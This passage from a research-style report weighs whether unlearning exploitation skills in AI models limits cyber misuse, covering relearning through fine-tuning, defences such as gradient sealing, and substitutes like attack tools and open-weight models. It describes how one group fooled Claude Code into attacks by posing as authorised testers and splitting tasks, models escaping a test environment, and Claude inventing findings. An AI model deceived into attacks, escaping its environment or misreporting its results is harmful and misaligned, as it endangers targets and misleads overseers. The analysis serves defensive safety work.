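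Mythos 5 did clearly better on CyScenarioBench, however, which also tests attacks with many stages. The benchmark's monitoring responds to the intruder, whereas the institute's networks only record detections, so evasion could explain some of the difference. CyScenarioBench has only nine scenarios, so the difference could also come from one or two on which Mythos 5 happened to do well.

### Adding cyber training instead

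OpenAI has done the reverse, giving general models extra training for security work. Comparing a model with and without this training is cleaner than comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5, because both versions start from the same model. VPN Central's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster* gives scores for both versions of GPT-5.5. In November 2026 OpenAI published a similar comparison of GPT-6 Cyber with its base model, GPT-6 Astra. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* gives the ExploitGym scores, and ETV Bharat gives the scores for a new test of breaking into websites.

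| Base model | Test | General version | Cyber version | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | CyberGym (triggering known flaws) | 81.8% | 85.6% | 3.8 | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | SEC-bench Pro (finding flaws) | 63.1% | 69.8% | 6.7 | 18% |
| GPT-5.5 | ExploitGym (building exploits) | 25.95% | 39.5% | 13.6 | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra | ExploitGym | 42.4% | 48.5% | 6.1 | 11% |
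| GPT-6 Astra | Website penetration testing | 32% | 40.3% | 8.3 | 12% |

GPT-5.5's extra training raised its exploitation scores by two to four times as many percentage points as its scores for finding and triggering flaws. That would fit exploitation depending largely on specific skills, which a developer could leave out of training. But CyberGym had little room for improvement, and Anthropic has dropped it for that reason. Measured by the share of failures that the training removed, the three gains are almost the same. By that measure, OpenAI's training improved security work as a whole, and leaving it out would hinder defenders about as much as attackers.

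Refusals make such comparisons harder to interpret. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of a set of advanced security requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it is built on, completed only 1.5%. Sol's later Linux exploits showed that it was more capable than that score suggested. ETV Bharat reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks on a test of remote exploits while Astra refused them all, so the result doesn't measure Astra's skill. However, according to Help Net Security, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber beat Astra on most cyber tasks, including those that Astra had attempted rather than refused.

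Some of the extra training was meant to keep the model within its assignment, not to teach it to attack. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that this training included a simulation modelled on an incident that summer, when OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into an online code repository. The model avoided attacking a service outside the permitted scope in 99.93% of tests, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

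OpenAI's November figures also allow a comparison between generations. GPT-5.6-Cyber, with its specialist training, scored 32.1% on ExploitGym. Astra, the next general model, scored 42.4% without the specialist stage. The step from one generation to the next was therefore worth at least 10 points, while specialist training added 6. (Earlier ExploitGym scores don't belong in this comparison. GPT-5.5-Cyber's 39.5% is higher than its successor's 32.1%, yet The Hacker News reports that the successor did better on the test, so OpenAI must have changed the settings.)

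A developer that skipped specialist training in the GPT-5.6 generation would therefore still have had a stronger exploiter one generation later. This holds only if Astra's training was general, and it is unclear how much cyber practice it included. Anthropic said it left cyber tasks out of training for Opus 5, but OpenAI has not said the same about Astra.

### Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5

The gap between Anthropic's two model lines has been closing in its later models. In September, Mythos 5.1 had moved further ahead of Opus 5, with 245 full exploits on Firefox 147 against 131. Anthropic then released Opus 5.5, followed by Mythos 5.2 in November. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5 found 81.3% of the 1,829 already public flaws in a test called CVE Rediscovery. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) adds that Mythos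 5.2 found 14.4% more than Mythos 5.1, which puts Mythos 5.1 at about 78%, slightly behind Opus 5.5. All three scores are probably too high, because some of these flaws may have been in the models' training text.

According to Mediasat, Anthropic says in a footnote that Mythos 5.2 is roughly on par with Opus 5.5 on its other evaluations. If these include the exploit-building tests, the cheaper Opus line had caught up with Mythos within four months of Opus 5's release.

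Anthropic may have kept cyber tasks out of Opus 5.5 as well, in which case general progress closed the gap and leaving them out delayed these skills by a few months at most. Or it may have put them back, in which case the result is some evidence that leaving them out had worked. Outsiders can see no change of policy. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi found no meaningful difference between the training summary for the 5.2 models and earlier ones, but those summaries have never been specific enough to show which tasks Anthropic used.

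## How further training brings the skill back

A model that cannot build exploits when it is released may later regain the skill. Companies often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own material. A software company would naturally use its patch histories, vulnerability advisories, incident reports and secure-coding lessons, all of which serve defence. But if unlearning only suppressed the exploitation skill, training on this related material might restore it. Researchers call this relearning.

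### Why a small update can undo a large change

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the mechanism with a tiny network whose score on a forbidden task is *w* · *u*. For exploitation, *u* could represent how well the model works out what the damaged memory controls, and *w* how strongly it uses that knowledge to build an attack.

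Suppose unlearning sets *w* to 0 and leaves *u* at 1, so that the score is 0. Someone then trains the network towards a score of 1, using the loss ½(*wu* − 1)². The gradient for *w* is (*wu* − 1) · *u*, which here equals −*u*. One training step of size 0.1 therefore raises *w* to 0.1*u*, and the score becomes

0.1 · *u*²

When *u* is 1, the step raises the score to 0.1. If unlearning had also cut *u* to 0.1, the same step would have raised the score to only 0.001. Both networks scored zero before the step, so no test could have distinguished them.

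A developer who wants the model to keep patching code has to leave *u* largely intact, because defenders also need to work out what the damaged memory controls. Keeping defensive ability may therefore preserve the part that lets the model relearn exploitation with little training.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, found a related weakness in Llama 3.1 8B. The model's activations on forget-set text vary mostly along a few directions that many passages share. Unlearning mainly moved the activations along those directions, and retraining moved them back, often reversing more than 90% of the change. Xiao and colleagues' simplified analysis puts the share of the change that retraining reverses in direction *k* at about

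1 − exp(−*c* · *σ<sub>k</sub>*² · *T*)

where *σ<sub>k</sub>*² is how much the activations vary in that direction, *T* is the number of training steps and *c* is a constant. If *c* · *σ<sub>k</sub>*² · *T* is 3 for a shared direction, retraining has reversed 95% of the change there. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance it has reversed only 3%, and reaching 95% would take a hundred times as many steps. Since related passages share the main directions, the retraining text doesn't have to contain what the model lost.

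Training on defensive text may be especially effective at restoring exploitation skills in a model treated with RMU, because RMU also disrupts how the model processes ordinary security text. The treated model probably predicts advisories and incident reports badly, so its loss on them starts high and training changes its weights a lot. The easiest way to lower that loss may be to undo the disruption, which would also help the model process exploit write-ups.

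### How to tell suppression from removal

If unlearning has destroyed the components of a skill, regaining it should take about as much training as learning it for the first time. A developer can check this by calculating

relearning ratio = training the unlearned model needs to reach a given score / training a similar model without the skill needs to reach it

Suppose a coding model that has never seen exploit material needs 20,000 worked examples before it can build exploit primitives for half the flaws in a test. If the unlearned model needs 400, the ratio of its count to the first model's is 0.02, and unlearning had suppressed the skill rather than removed it. If it needs 18,000, the ratio is 0.9 and most of the skill was gone. A ratio above 1 would mean the treatment obstructs learning. Something like this happened with Glarou and Jaggi's treated model, which relearned medicine far more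 slowly than a model that was only filtered.

The retraining material must not contain the answers to the test. Xiao and colleagues therefore split the material to be unlearned into two parts that share as little information as possible. They unlearn both parts, retrain on one (80% of the material) and test on the other. A large rise in the test score suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights, but doesn't prove it, because the retraining may also teach something general that helps with both parts. Giving the same training to a model that never had the knowledge would show how large that effect is.

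Relearning results can also mislead when unlearning has damaged the whole model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that a version of Zephyr-7B treated with gradient ascent regained 16.5 percentage points on the forgotten subject after retraining. But its general accuracy also rose from 26.3% to 54.5%, so the training had partly repaired a broken model. Three versions of Llama 3.1 8B that unlearning had broken did not recover, and regained at most 1.2 points. Such small gains could be mistaken for resistance to relearning, but these models were useless for everything else. A developer should therefore check that an unlearned model still learns a harmless subject at a normal speed.

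For exploitation, the fair comparison for an unlearned model is a model that programs equally well but never saw exploit material. A blank network would need so much training to build an exploit that any unlearned model would appear to have kept the skill. But the model that programs well might learn exploitation from a few hundred examples, because it already knows how to debug and reason about memory. The ratio between the training the two models need could then be close to 1, showing that unlearning had removed everything specific to exploitation, even though a little training would still bring the skill back. A developer therefore needs to know the absolute amount of training required as well as the ratio.

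### What retraining recovered

In the first version of the WMDP paper, from 2024, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the right answers from the activations of unlearned models. The probes did only slightly better than guessing at every layer, which they took as evidence that the knowledge was not just superficially hidden. But when they unlearned Mistral-7B with their early method, Cut, and then trained it on more text until its loss stopped falling, its performance on WMDP-Cyber came back. A probe's failure to find knowledge is evidently a poor guide to whether further training can restore it.

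It is unclear whether this further training used the cyber retain set, as in the description of the experiment, or the forget set, as in the graph's caption. If the description is right, ordinary computing text was enough to bring hacking knowledge back, which would be much more worrying for a developer with customers.

In *Beyond Forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried to restore the knowledge that models had lost through RMU and similar unlearning methods. They retrained the models on as few as five samples from the cyber forget set, and on related harmless text or Wikipedia articles. Attacks that changed the weights often restored accuracy to near its original level, and retraining on biology text also restored cyber knowledge. Xiao and colleagues cite work by Fan and others in which training on harmless, unrelated tasks accidentally undid unlearning.

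Xiao and colleagues report the clearest figures for cyber. Llama 3.1 8B originally scored 57.6% on their filtered version of WMDP-Cyber. RMU reduced this to 28.7%, and retraining on the other part of the forget material brought it back to 54.6%. The model regained about 90% of what it had lost, even though the retraining was designed not to cover the test questions.

Very little training data can also restore hazardous biology knowledge. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) describes using NPO to make Zephyr-7B unlearn biological hazards, then retraining it on 60 samples from the forget set. Unlearning effectiveness fell from 0.74 to 0.37. If that measure is one minus exam accuracy, the model's accuracy rose from 26% to 63%, close to the about 65% that Zephyr-7B scores before unlearning.

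A good score straight after unlearning may not last through further training. In the TRIAGE tests on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Zephyr-7B, models treated with the methods that looked best before retraining regained the most skill afterwards.

All of these results come from exam questions. Recovering a procedure could take more training than recovering facts, because the model has to carry out many steps correctly. It could also take less, since a model with tools can practise and learn from its failures.

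### What a customer's defensive data might do

None of these experiments retrained a model on patch histories, advisories, incident reports or secure-coding lessons, so the effect of such material has to be inferred. These four kinds of material overlap with an attacker's work to different degrees.

| Customer's material | What it usually contains | What it seems most likely to revive |
|---|---|---|
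| Patch histories | Faulty code, the fix, often a test that triggers the flaw | Debugging and reasoning about memory |
| Vulnerability advisories | The type of flaw, the affected software, its severity | Facts about known flaws, but little procedure |
| Incident reports | What an intruder did, in order, and what the logs recorded | Lateral movement and evasion |
| Secure-coding lessons | Unsafe patterns and safer replacements | Recognising flaws |

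One entry in the patch history of the sign-in screen described earlier could record the 500-letter name, the crash, which stored value the letters overwrote, and the missing length check. That covers all the steps the attacker and defender share. If unlearning left the attacker's remaining steps in the weights, training on thousands of such entries could plausibly restore the model's access to them. If unlearning removed those steps, the model would have to use the entries to work them out again, which is much harder.

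Models trained specifically for security offer some indirect evidence. The gains from training on CTF-Dojo's few hundred solved puzzles and on CVE-Factory's repair tasks show that a modest amount of security data can improve a model considerably. But neither study shows whether training on defensive tasks also improves offensive skills, and none of the models had undergone unlearning beforehand.

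A direct test would start with a model that was very good at exploitation before unlearning the skill. Researchers would train a separate copy on each of the four kinds of material, and one more on the same amount of ordinary code with no security content. They would then test every copy on patching and exploiting the same flaws. If the copy trained on ordinary code recovered as much exploitation skill as the others, recovery would not require security material, and almost any customer who trains the model on code could bring the skill back.

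### Making a model harder to retrain

In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates an attack by retraining a copy of the model on forbidden material, measures how much of the skill returns, and adjusts the original so that less returns next time. This takes a lot of computing power because every adjustment requires another simulated attack, and it prepares the model only for attacks that resemble the simulated ones.

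Defences against retraining have done poorly in broad tests. *TamperBench* (2026) covers 21 open-weight models and nine ways of tampering with them, including some harmless fine-tuning. It finds that current defences applied during safety training are "largely unsuccessful". The benchmark covers model safety in general, so it doesn't show how hard it would be to recover exploitation skills despite these defences.

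Xiao and colleagues based their remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU), on their explanation of relearning. MCU leaves the shared directions out of the unlearning loss, so unlearning must act on directions that retraining restores slowly. They combined MCU with an earlier method, CIR, which removes the shared directions from each weight update. The table gives their results on Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 65.1% on MMLU before unlearning. MLP Breaking is an unlearning method that pushes the outputs of some of the model's internal blocks away from their original direction.

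| Method | MMLU after unlearning | WMDP-Cyber after unlearning | WMDP-Cyber after retraining | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% | 87% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 31.7% | 43.3% | 45% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% | 94% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% | 45% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 18% |

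With the best combination, further training restored only 18% of the loss, and the MMLU score fell by 0.4 points. This is the most encouraging result on WMDP-Cyber, though adding MCU to RMU without CIR made almost no difference. The test part contains fewer than 400 questions, so each score has a margin of about 4 points or more either way, unless Xiao and colleagues averaged over several splits. The retain set was harmless text from the same field, which should protect neighbouring subjects better than encyclopaedia articles do. But the overall MMLU score can change little even when the computer security score falls heavily, as happened with RMU.

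Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGTAO*, report less damage to computer security knowledge. They search for small changes to the model's activations that would revive forgotten answers, then train the model to withstand them. Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP-Cyber fell to 25.3%, while its computer security score rose from 65% to 68%. They measured these scores before any retraining, though, and a model that withstands changes to its activations may not withstand changes to its weights.

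### Gradient sealing

Li, Wang and colleagues propose gradient sealing, which weakens the route by which further training would restore the skill. It acts on gates, which are units in the network that control how much of a signal passes through.

1. Make a disposable copy of the model and train it briefly on forbidden text.
2. Find the gates whose inputs rise most during this training, then discard the copy.
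3. Train the original model to push the inputs of those gates far below zero on forbidden text.
4. During step 3, also train it to stop giving forbidden answers and to keep its ordinary abilities.

The slope of a gate's curve measures how much its output changes when its input changes slightly. For the type of gate in these models, the slope is 0.5 at an input of 0, but its size is only about 0.05 at −4 and 0.001 at −9. Training uses these slopes to correct the weights, so a gate deep in the flat region passes on almost no correction. Pushing a gate into that region corresponds to reducing both *u* and *w* in the tiny network from earlier.

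Li, Wang and colleagues tested sealing on Zephyr-7B. They gave half of the WMDP cyber documents to the defender and the other half to the attacker, who retrained each model on roughly a million tokens. After retraining, the sealed model scored 30.2% on WMDP-Cyber, compared with 31.1% for the model treated with NPO, 32.5% for the one treated with RMU, and 43.8% for the untreated model. The untreated model usually scores 44%, so retraining on the attacker's documents added little new knowledge that WMDP-Cyber measures.

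The difference between sealing and NPO is too small to mean much, because the exam's margin is about 2 points and each result comes from a single run. RepNoise, an older defence designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning, did worse than plain NPO, at 35.0%. The attack also seems to have been mild, and a developer can't assume that customers will stop after a million tokens. RMU stayed near 32% here, but in Xiao and colleagues' experiment, which used a different model and different retraining, nearly all of the removed skill returned.

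A separate experiment on TOFU's fictional authors shows how retraining weakens a seal. In Qwen3.5-2B, sealing reduced the average size of the chosen gates' slopes by 23% on the attacker's text. Ten passes of retraining on that text reversed about 72% of this reduction. The sealed model still revealed slightly less than the others at the end, but the gap had narrowed.

The largest Qwen model in the study, Qwen3.5-9B, lost nearly all its protection when it was trained on facts that the defender had not used. Li, Wang and colleagues measured how much of the ending of each forbidden answer a model could predict. After five passes over those facts, the sealed model predicted 92.9%, against 90.9% for the untreated model. The sealed model predicted only 45.1% when the defender had prepared with the same facts that the attacker later taught. A seal therefore seems to depend heavily on guessing what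 people will train on, and a customer's patch history is difficult to guess.

All the defended models in the cyber comparison kept at least 95% of Zephyr-7B's original MMLU score, a loss of at most about 3 points. Other models in the study could still learn economics after sealing. Neither result shows whether a sealed model can still learn to patch. If exploitation and patching use the same gates, a seal strong enough to stop a customer from restoring exploitation could also stop them from improving the model's patching.

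### Distilling the unlearned model into a fresh one

Distillation avoids reusing the old weights. The developer runs the unlearned model, called the teacher, on a large amount of text and trains a fresh model, the student, to match its predictions. Any skill that remains in the teacher's weights but doesn't affect its predictions has no obvious way to reach the student. If this works, the relearning ratio should be close to 1.

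The main drawback of distillation is that it requires another large training run. If the developer shortens that run, the student will probably be weaker at everything, including coding. The student also copies any unintended damage to the teacher. If RMU has made the teacher produce nonsense about computer security, the student will learn to produce nonsense too, unless the developer leaves that text out and teaches the subject some other way.

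Even a perfect distillation can at most make exploitation as hard to relearn as it would be to learn for the first time. That may not be very hard for a student that debugs and patches as well as its teacher, because it has already learnt most of what an attacker needs.

### Who can retrain the model

Relearning matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then train the model on anything for as long as they like, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies. Shankar and colleagues point out that most evaluations of unlearning assume an attacker who can only send prompts, which understates the threat in most real uses. Li and colleagues write that Cut does not prevent relearning in openly released models. They designed it for models that stay on the developer's servers.

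A developer that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model has more control. It can inspect their data, although a legitimate patch history would pass a filter for malicious material. It can also test each customer's version for exploitation skill before deploying it. Li and colleagues suggest applying unlearning again after the customer's training, but a method as blunt as RMU might also remove the security knowledge that the customer paid to add.

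If a developer keeps the weights private and offers no fine-tuning, outsiders can't retrain the model. They can still give it information while it works, without changing the weights.

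## Tools, documents and other models as substitutes

An agent (a model that runs its own commands) may be able to use an exploit that somebody else wrote even if it can't write one itself. Removing exploitation skills from a model is therefore less effective the more of those skills an attacker can supply from outside it.

Packaged security tools can replace part of the exploitation skill removed from a model. Scanners list the machines and programs on a network and flag known vulnerabilities. Exploitation frameworks such as Metasploit include ready-made exploits, and credential-testing tools try passwords or keys on many machines. Penetration testers use all of these legally. The agent can also read documents while it works, such as advisories, patches and published proofs of concept. Alternatively, the attacker can give the difficult step to a second model that still has the skill.

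A tool carries out a step for the agent, but an agent that reads a document still has to carry out the step itself. A second model can do work that nobody has built a tool for.

### What a tool leaves to the agent

Suppose the flaw in the earlier sign-in screen has become public and somebody has added an exploit for it to a framework. An agent runs a scanner, finds the vulnerable version and launches the exploit. It gains control of the front-desk machine without any information about the 64-character limit. But the payroll server doesn't appear in the scan, because outsiders can't reach it. The agent has to infer this, scan again from the front-desk machine and find a password that works on the next machine. If the company has patched the sign-in screen, the exploit fails and the agent needs another way in.

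| Stage | What a packaged tool supplies | What the agent must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Lists of machines, programs and versions | Choose a target and pick out the few lines that matter |
| Finding a flaw | Matches with known vulnerabilities, crashes from fuzzing | Judge which matches are real, and read the code if nobody has reported a flaw |
| Building an exploit | Ready-made exploits for some known flaws | Write one where none exists |
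| Gaining a foothold | Delivery of the exploit, a program that keeps access | Notice a failure and try another route |
| Raising privileges | Checks for common mistakes in settings, more ready-made exploits | Decide which results are usable |
| Moving laterally | Testing of stolen credentials, remote control of machines | Plan a route and remember what it has already reached |
| Evading detection | Standard disguises, many of which security software recognises | Work out what the defenders record and adapt to it |
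| Acting on the goal | Searching, copying and encrypting files | Recognise which data are valuable |

Most of the right-hand column is planning, reading and recovering from errors. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) similarly lists reading varied tool output, keeping to a strategy over many steps and deciding when to change course. Agents have the same difficulties in software engineering and web browsing, so they don't seem specific to hacking. Successfully removing exploitation skills would leave these general abilities intact, because a programming assistant needs them too.

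Recovering from an error sometimes takes attack knowledge. Anthropic describes a summer 2025 simulation in which a pre-built tool for bypassing a Windows security feature sometimes failed. Once, when it did, Claude Sonnet 4 switched to a different technique that it already knew. A model without that knowledge would have had to look up the alternative.

### The same model with and without a layer of tools

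In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) measured how much tooling matters by keeping the model the same and changing the tools it acted through. They built 40 simulated company networks of 22 to 50 machines. The model had to steal key files on ten networks and take full control of key machines on the other 30. It got five attempts per network, of up to 75 minutes each. A network counted as a success if the model captured at least one of these targets in at least one attempt.

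In one condition, the model wrote individual commands for the attacker's machine, which ran Linux with standard security tools. In the other, it used Incalmo, a software layer with five high-level commands: scan a network, move to another machine, raise privileges, search a machine for information, and copy data out. When the model calls the command to move to another machine, Incalmo works out a possible route, finds an exploit for a known flaw in its own library or Metasploit's, runs it, and installs a program that keeps control of the machine. It also records what the model has discovered for the model to look up later.

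Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 3 of the 40 networks without Incalmo and on 37 with it. On 28 networks, all five attempts with it succeeded. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15.

Singer and colleagues then tried ten models on ten of the networks and took parts of Incalmo away.

| What the model could use | Result on ten networks |
|---|---|
| All of Incalmo | Each model succeeded on 6 to 9 |
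| The five high-level commands, but no access to the records | 1 to 5 fewer successes, depending on the model |
| The records and 19 low-level commands, but no high-level ones | No model succeeded on any |

The 19 low-level commands included ready-made exploits, so a lack of exploit-writing skill can't explain why every model failed with them. When models wrote their own commands, 47% to 90% of their actions were irrelevant to the goal, and they ran some of the relevant ones incorrectly. Incalmo's high-level commands left the model far fewer decisions and made each step more reliable.

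Tools without a model also did badly. Caldera, a program that imitates attackers, has a library of more than 1,000 actions and chooses among them using fixed strategies. On the same ten networks, it made little progress and often attacked the attacker's own machine.

Incalmo would probably do less well elsewhere than its 37 successes suggest. The networks had no defenders, and every route used known flaws or configuration mistakes. Summarising an earlier version of the work, Anthropic says that some of the tooling was built with these scenarios in mind and that real networks would require more. Sonnet 4 captured every target on only nine of the 40 networks, and none on three. On those three, it needed to scan from inside the network as well as from outside, and didn't account for the possibility that the two scans would give different results.

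Singer and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 3.5 carry out Incalmo's steps itself by writing the low-level commands. It failed on all three networks they tried when it did all five kinds of step, but succeeded on all three when it handled only lateral movement (moving between machines) and Incalmo did the rest. Removing lateral movement from such a model would have achieved little, because Incalmo could already do that step for it.

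### When a stronger model replaces the tool

In a follow-up, Anthropic compared three setups on the network modelled on the 2017 break-in at the credit agency Equifax. Sonnet 3.5 with standard tools and a command line got stuck examining its own machine and stopped before scanning the network. With the Incalmo toolkit, the same model took data from all 48 databases. The newer Sonnet 4.5 succeeded without Incalmo in two of five attempts. It recognised the vulnerable program, recalled the flaw and reproduced a known exploit for it. Without Incalmo, however, it made no meaningful progress on five of the nine networks in the follow-up.

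Unlearning could plausibly remove Sonnet 4.5's memory of a well-known exploit. But the exploit is also in the library, and Sonnet 3.5 could use it without being able to write it. An attacker could therefore make up for the removal by installing software.

Newer studies of agents mostly change several things at once. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compares an older agent, which runs the open model Kimi K2.5 and relies on a person to carry out its suggestions, with a newer autonomous agent running Claude. The agents differ in model, software, memory and amount of human help, and the targets have public walkthroughs. The comparison can show that attack agents have improved, but not how much of the improvement came from tools. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, concludes that memory, retrieval and rules for using tools can affect results as much as the underlying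 model. If so, a test of whether exploitation skills have been removed has to give the model good tooling, or the removal will look more effective than it is.

### GTG-1002: ordinary tools in a real campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it considers Chinese and state-sponsored. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and says the group broke into a handful of them. The group persuaded Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that it was doing authorised security testing, and split the attacks into small tasks that each looked harmless.

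Anthropic reports that the operation relied "overwhelmingly on open source penetration testing tools", such as network scanners, password crackers and frameworks for attacking databases. The group's own software mostly connected these tools to Claude and tracked progress. Anthropic concludes that cyber capability increasingly comes from coordinating common tools rather than technical innovation.

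But Claude did more than operate tools. In one example, it found a flaw that let outsiders make a server send requests on their behalf, wrote an attack for it and checked that the attack worked. This took Claude one to four hours, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. Claude then tested stolen credentials across internal systems and worked out what each one gave access to.

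A model that couldn't exploit memory flaws might still have carried out nearly all of the campaign, since the example was a web flaw and the later stages relied on credentials and database searches. Stopping the campaign would have required removing much more, including ordinary security and administration skills.

Anthropic's account is hard for other security teams to check, however, because it names no victims and includes no technical traces such as network addresses or file fingerprints. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but it bases this on the volume and speed of the activity, which are weak evidence of how hard each part was. People chose the targets and approved the move to each riskier stage. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.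 The account also doesn't show how many intrusions a skilled group would have managed with the same tools and no model.

### Documents that the agent reads as it works

Advisories and patches only point an agent to a flaw, but a published exploit with commentary shows how to use it. The agent may then only have to adapt the exploit to a new version of the software.

Showing a model where the flaw is may not be enough for it to build an exploit. In ExploitBench, three of the public models never built an exploit primitive, even when given the patch.

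A stronger model can do much more with public information. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3-Flash, a small model from the Chinese company Z.ai, combined a recently disclosed Chrome vulnerability and another known flaw into a working exploit after Anthropic gave it public information about both. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40. But GLM-5.3-Flash evidently had some exploitation skill of its own, so a fair test of documents as a substitute would give the same documents to a model before and after that skill is removed.

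Removing facts from a model is fairly pointless if an agent can look them up in documents. Irregular tested the larger GLM-5.3 on finding flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had memorised contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Unlearning that code would lower the model's score in such a test, but an attacker's agent could download the original code.

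Whether documents can substitute for the removed skill also depends on how the developer removed it. A model that never saw exploit write-ups during training can still read one normally when somebody supplies it. A model treated with RMU may produce nonsense instead. That could stop documents from working as a substitute, but it would also affect a defender who gives the model an advisory.

### Open-weight models as a second model

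The second model could be an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. An attacker could have a closed model plan an attack and run the tools, and use the open-weight model only for exploits. If the open-weight model is also good enough at planning and running tools, the attacker doesn't need the closed one.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argue that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, brought advanced cyber capabilities to open-weight models. The Anthropic researchers say it can build complete exploits without human help, and that simple techniques get past its safeguards. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 produced a full exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

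On a separate Anthropic test of taking control of programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that two other popular open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero. Attackers therefore had few open models to choose from for this kind of work at the time of the test.

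Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so outside measurements are useful. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open and closed models on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks before GLM-5.3 came out. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) separately assessed the previous version, GLM-5.2. The table matches each open model with a closed one that performed about as well.

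| Open-weight model | Measured by | Similar closed model | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Fasano and colleagues, ExploitBench | Mythos Preview | 4 |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed. AISI considers its network results weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also cautioned that nobody could predict from the narrower gap whether open models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 soon matched that jump, at least on ExploitBench.

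Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 is unusually strong for an open-weight model. Its result on CyScenarioBench, which tests multi-stage attacks, was the best Irregular had recorded for such a model, but it completed only three of the 13 scenarios at least once.

Z.ai's own figures suggest that exploitation is where open models lag most. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that the company gave GLM-5.3 a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests finding and confirming flaws, and Mythos 5 a score of 83.8%. On ExploitBench, it gave them 54.4% and 78.0% respectively. Nobody had independently verified these scores. (They evidently count partial progress, since GLM-5.3 produced full exploits in only 12% of Anthropic's attempts.)

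It is harder to tell whether attackers are making much use of such models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) mentions that researchers at Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, but it doesn't show that the attackers needed a model with strong exploitation skill.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in early October that little had visibly changed in the month since GLM-5.3's release. He thought that even an open release of Mythos Preview in April would have been more or less fine. A series of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, and in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) he largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it. He cited a test in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from any Firefox user who opened it. An attacker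 would still have to get people to visit the site, so the exploit is only one step in doing harm. Because the same is true of exploits from closed models, this is a reason to expect less damage from exploitation skill in general, but it doesn't make GLM-5.3 a worse substitute.

### Which removals still cost the attacker something

Removing a model's ability to write an exploit for a known flaw achieves almost nothing if a packaged framework already contains a reliable one. The same is true of removing its ability to carry out routine lateral movement with stolen passwords, which packaged tools replace just as easily.

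No library contains a new exploit for a hardened, unfamiliar program. Documents may help with parts of the work of writing one, but only a second model or a human expert can supply the skill the model lacks.

Defenders of removal can also argue that standard tools are easier to stop. Security companies can download the same frameworks and write detection rules for them, and a scanner that contacts every machine on a network leaves obvious traces. At its busiest, GTG-1002 made several requests per second, and its sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Ready-made exploits also fail on patched software, so an attacker who depends on tools is limited to targets that are slow to patch or have poor monitoring.

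The size of this disadvantage is uncertain, because neither Singer and colleagues' networks nor AISI's had active defenders. Many real companies are also slow to patch. The Equifax intruders, for example, got in through a flaw that had been public for two months.

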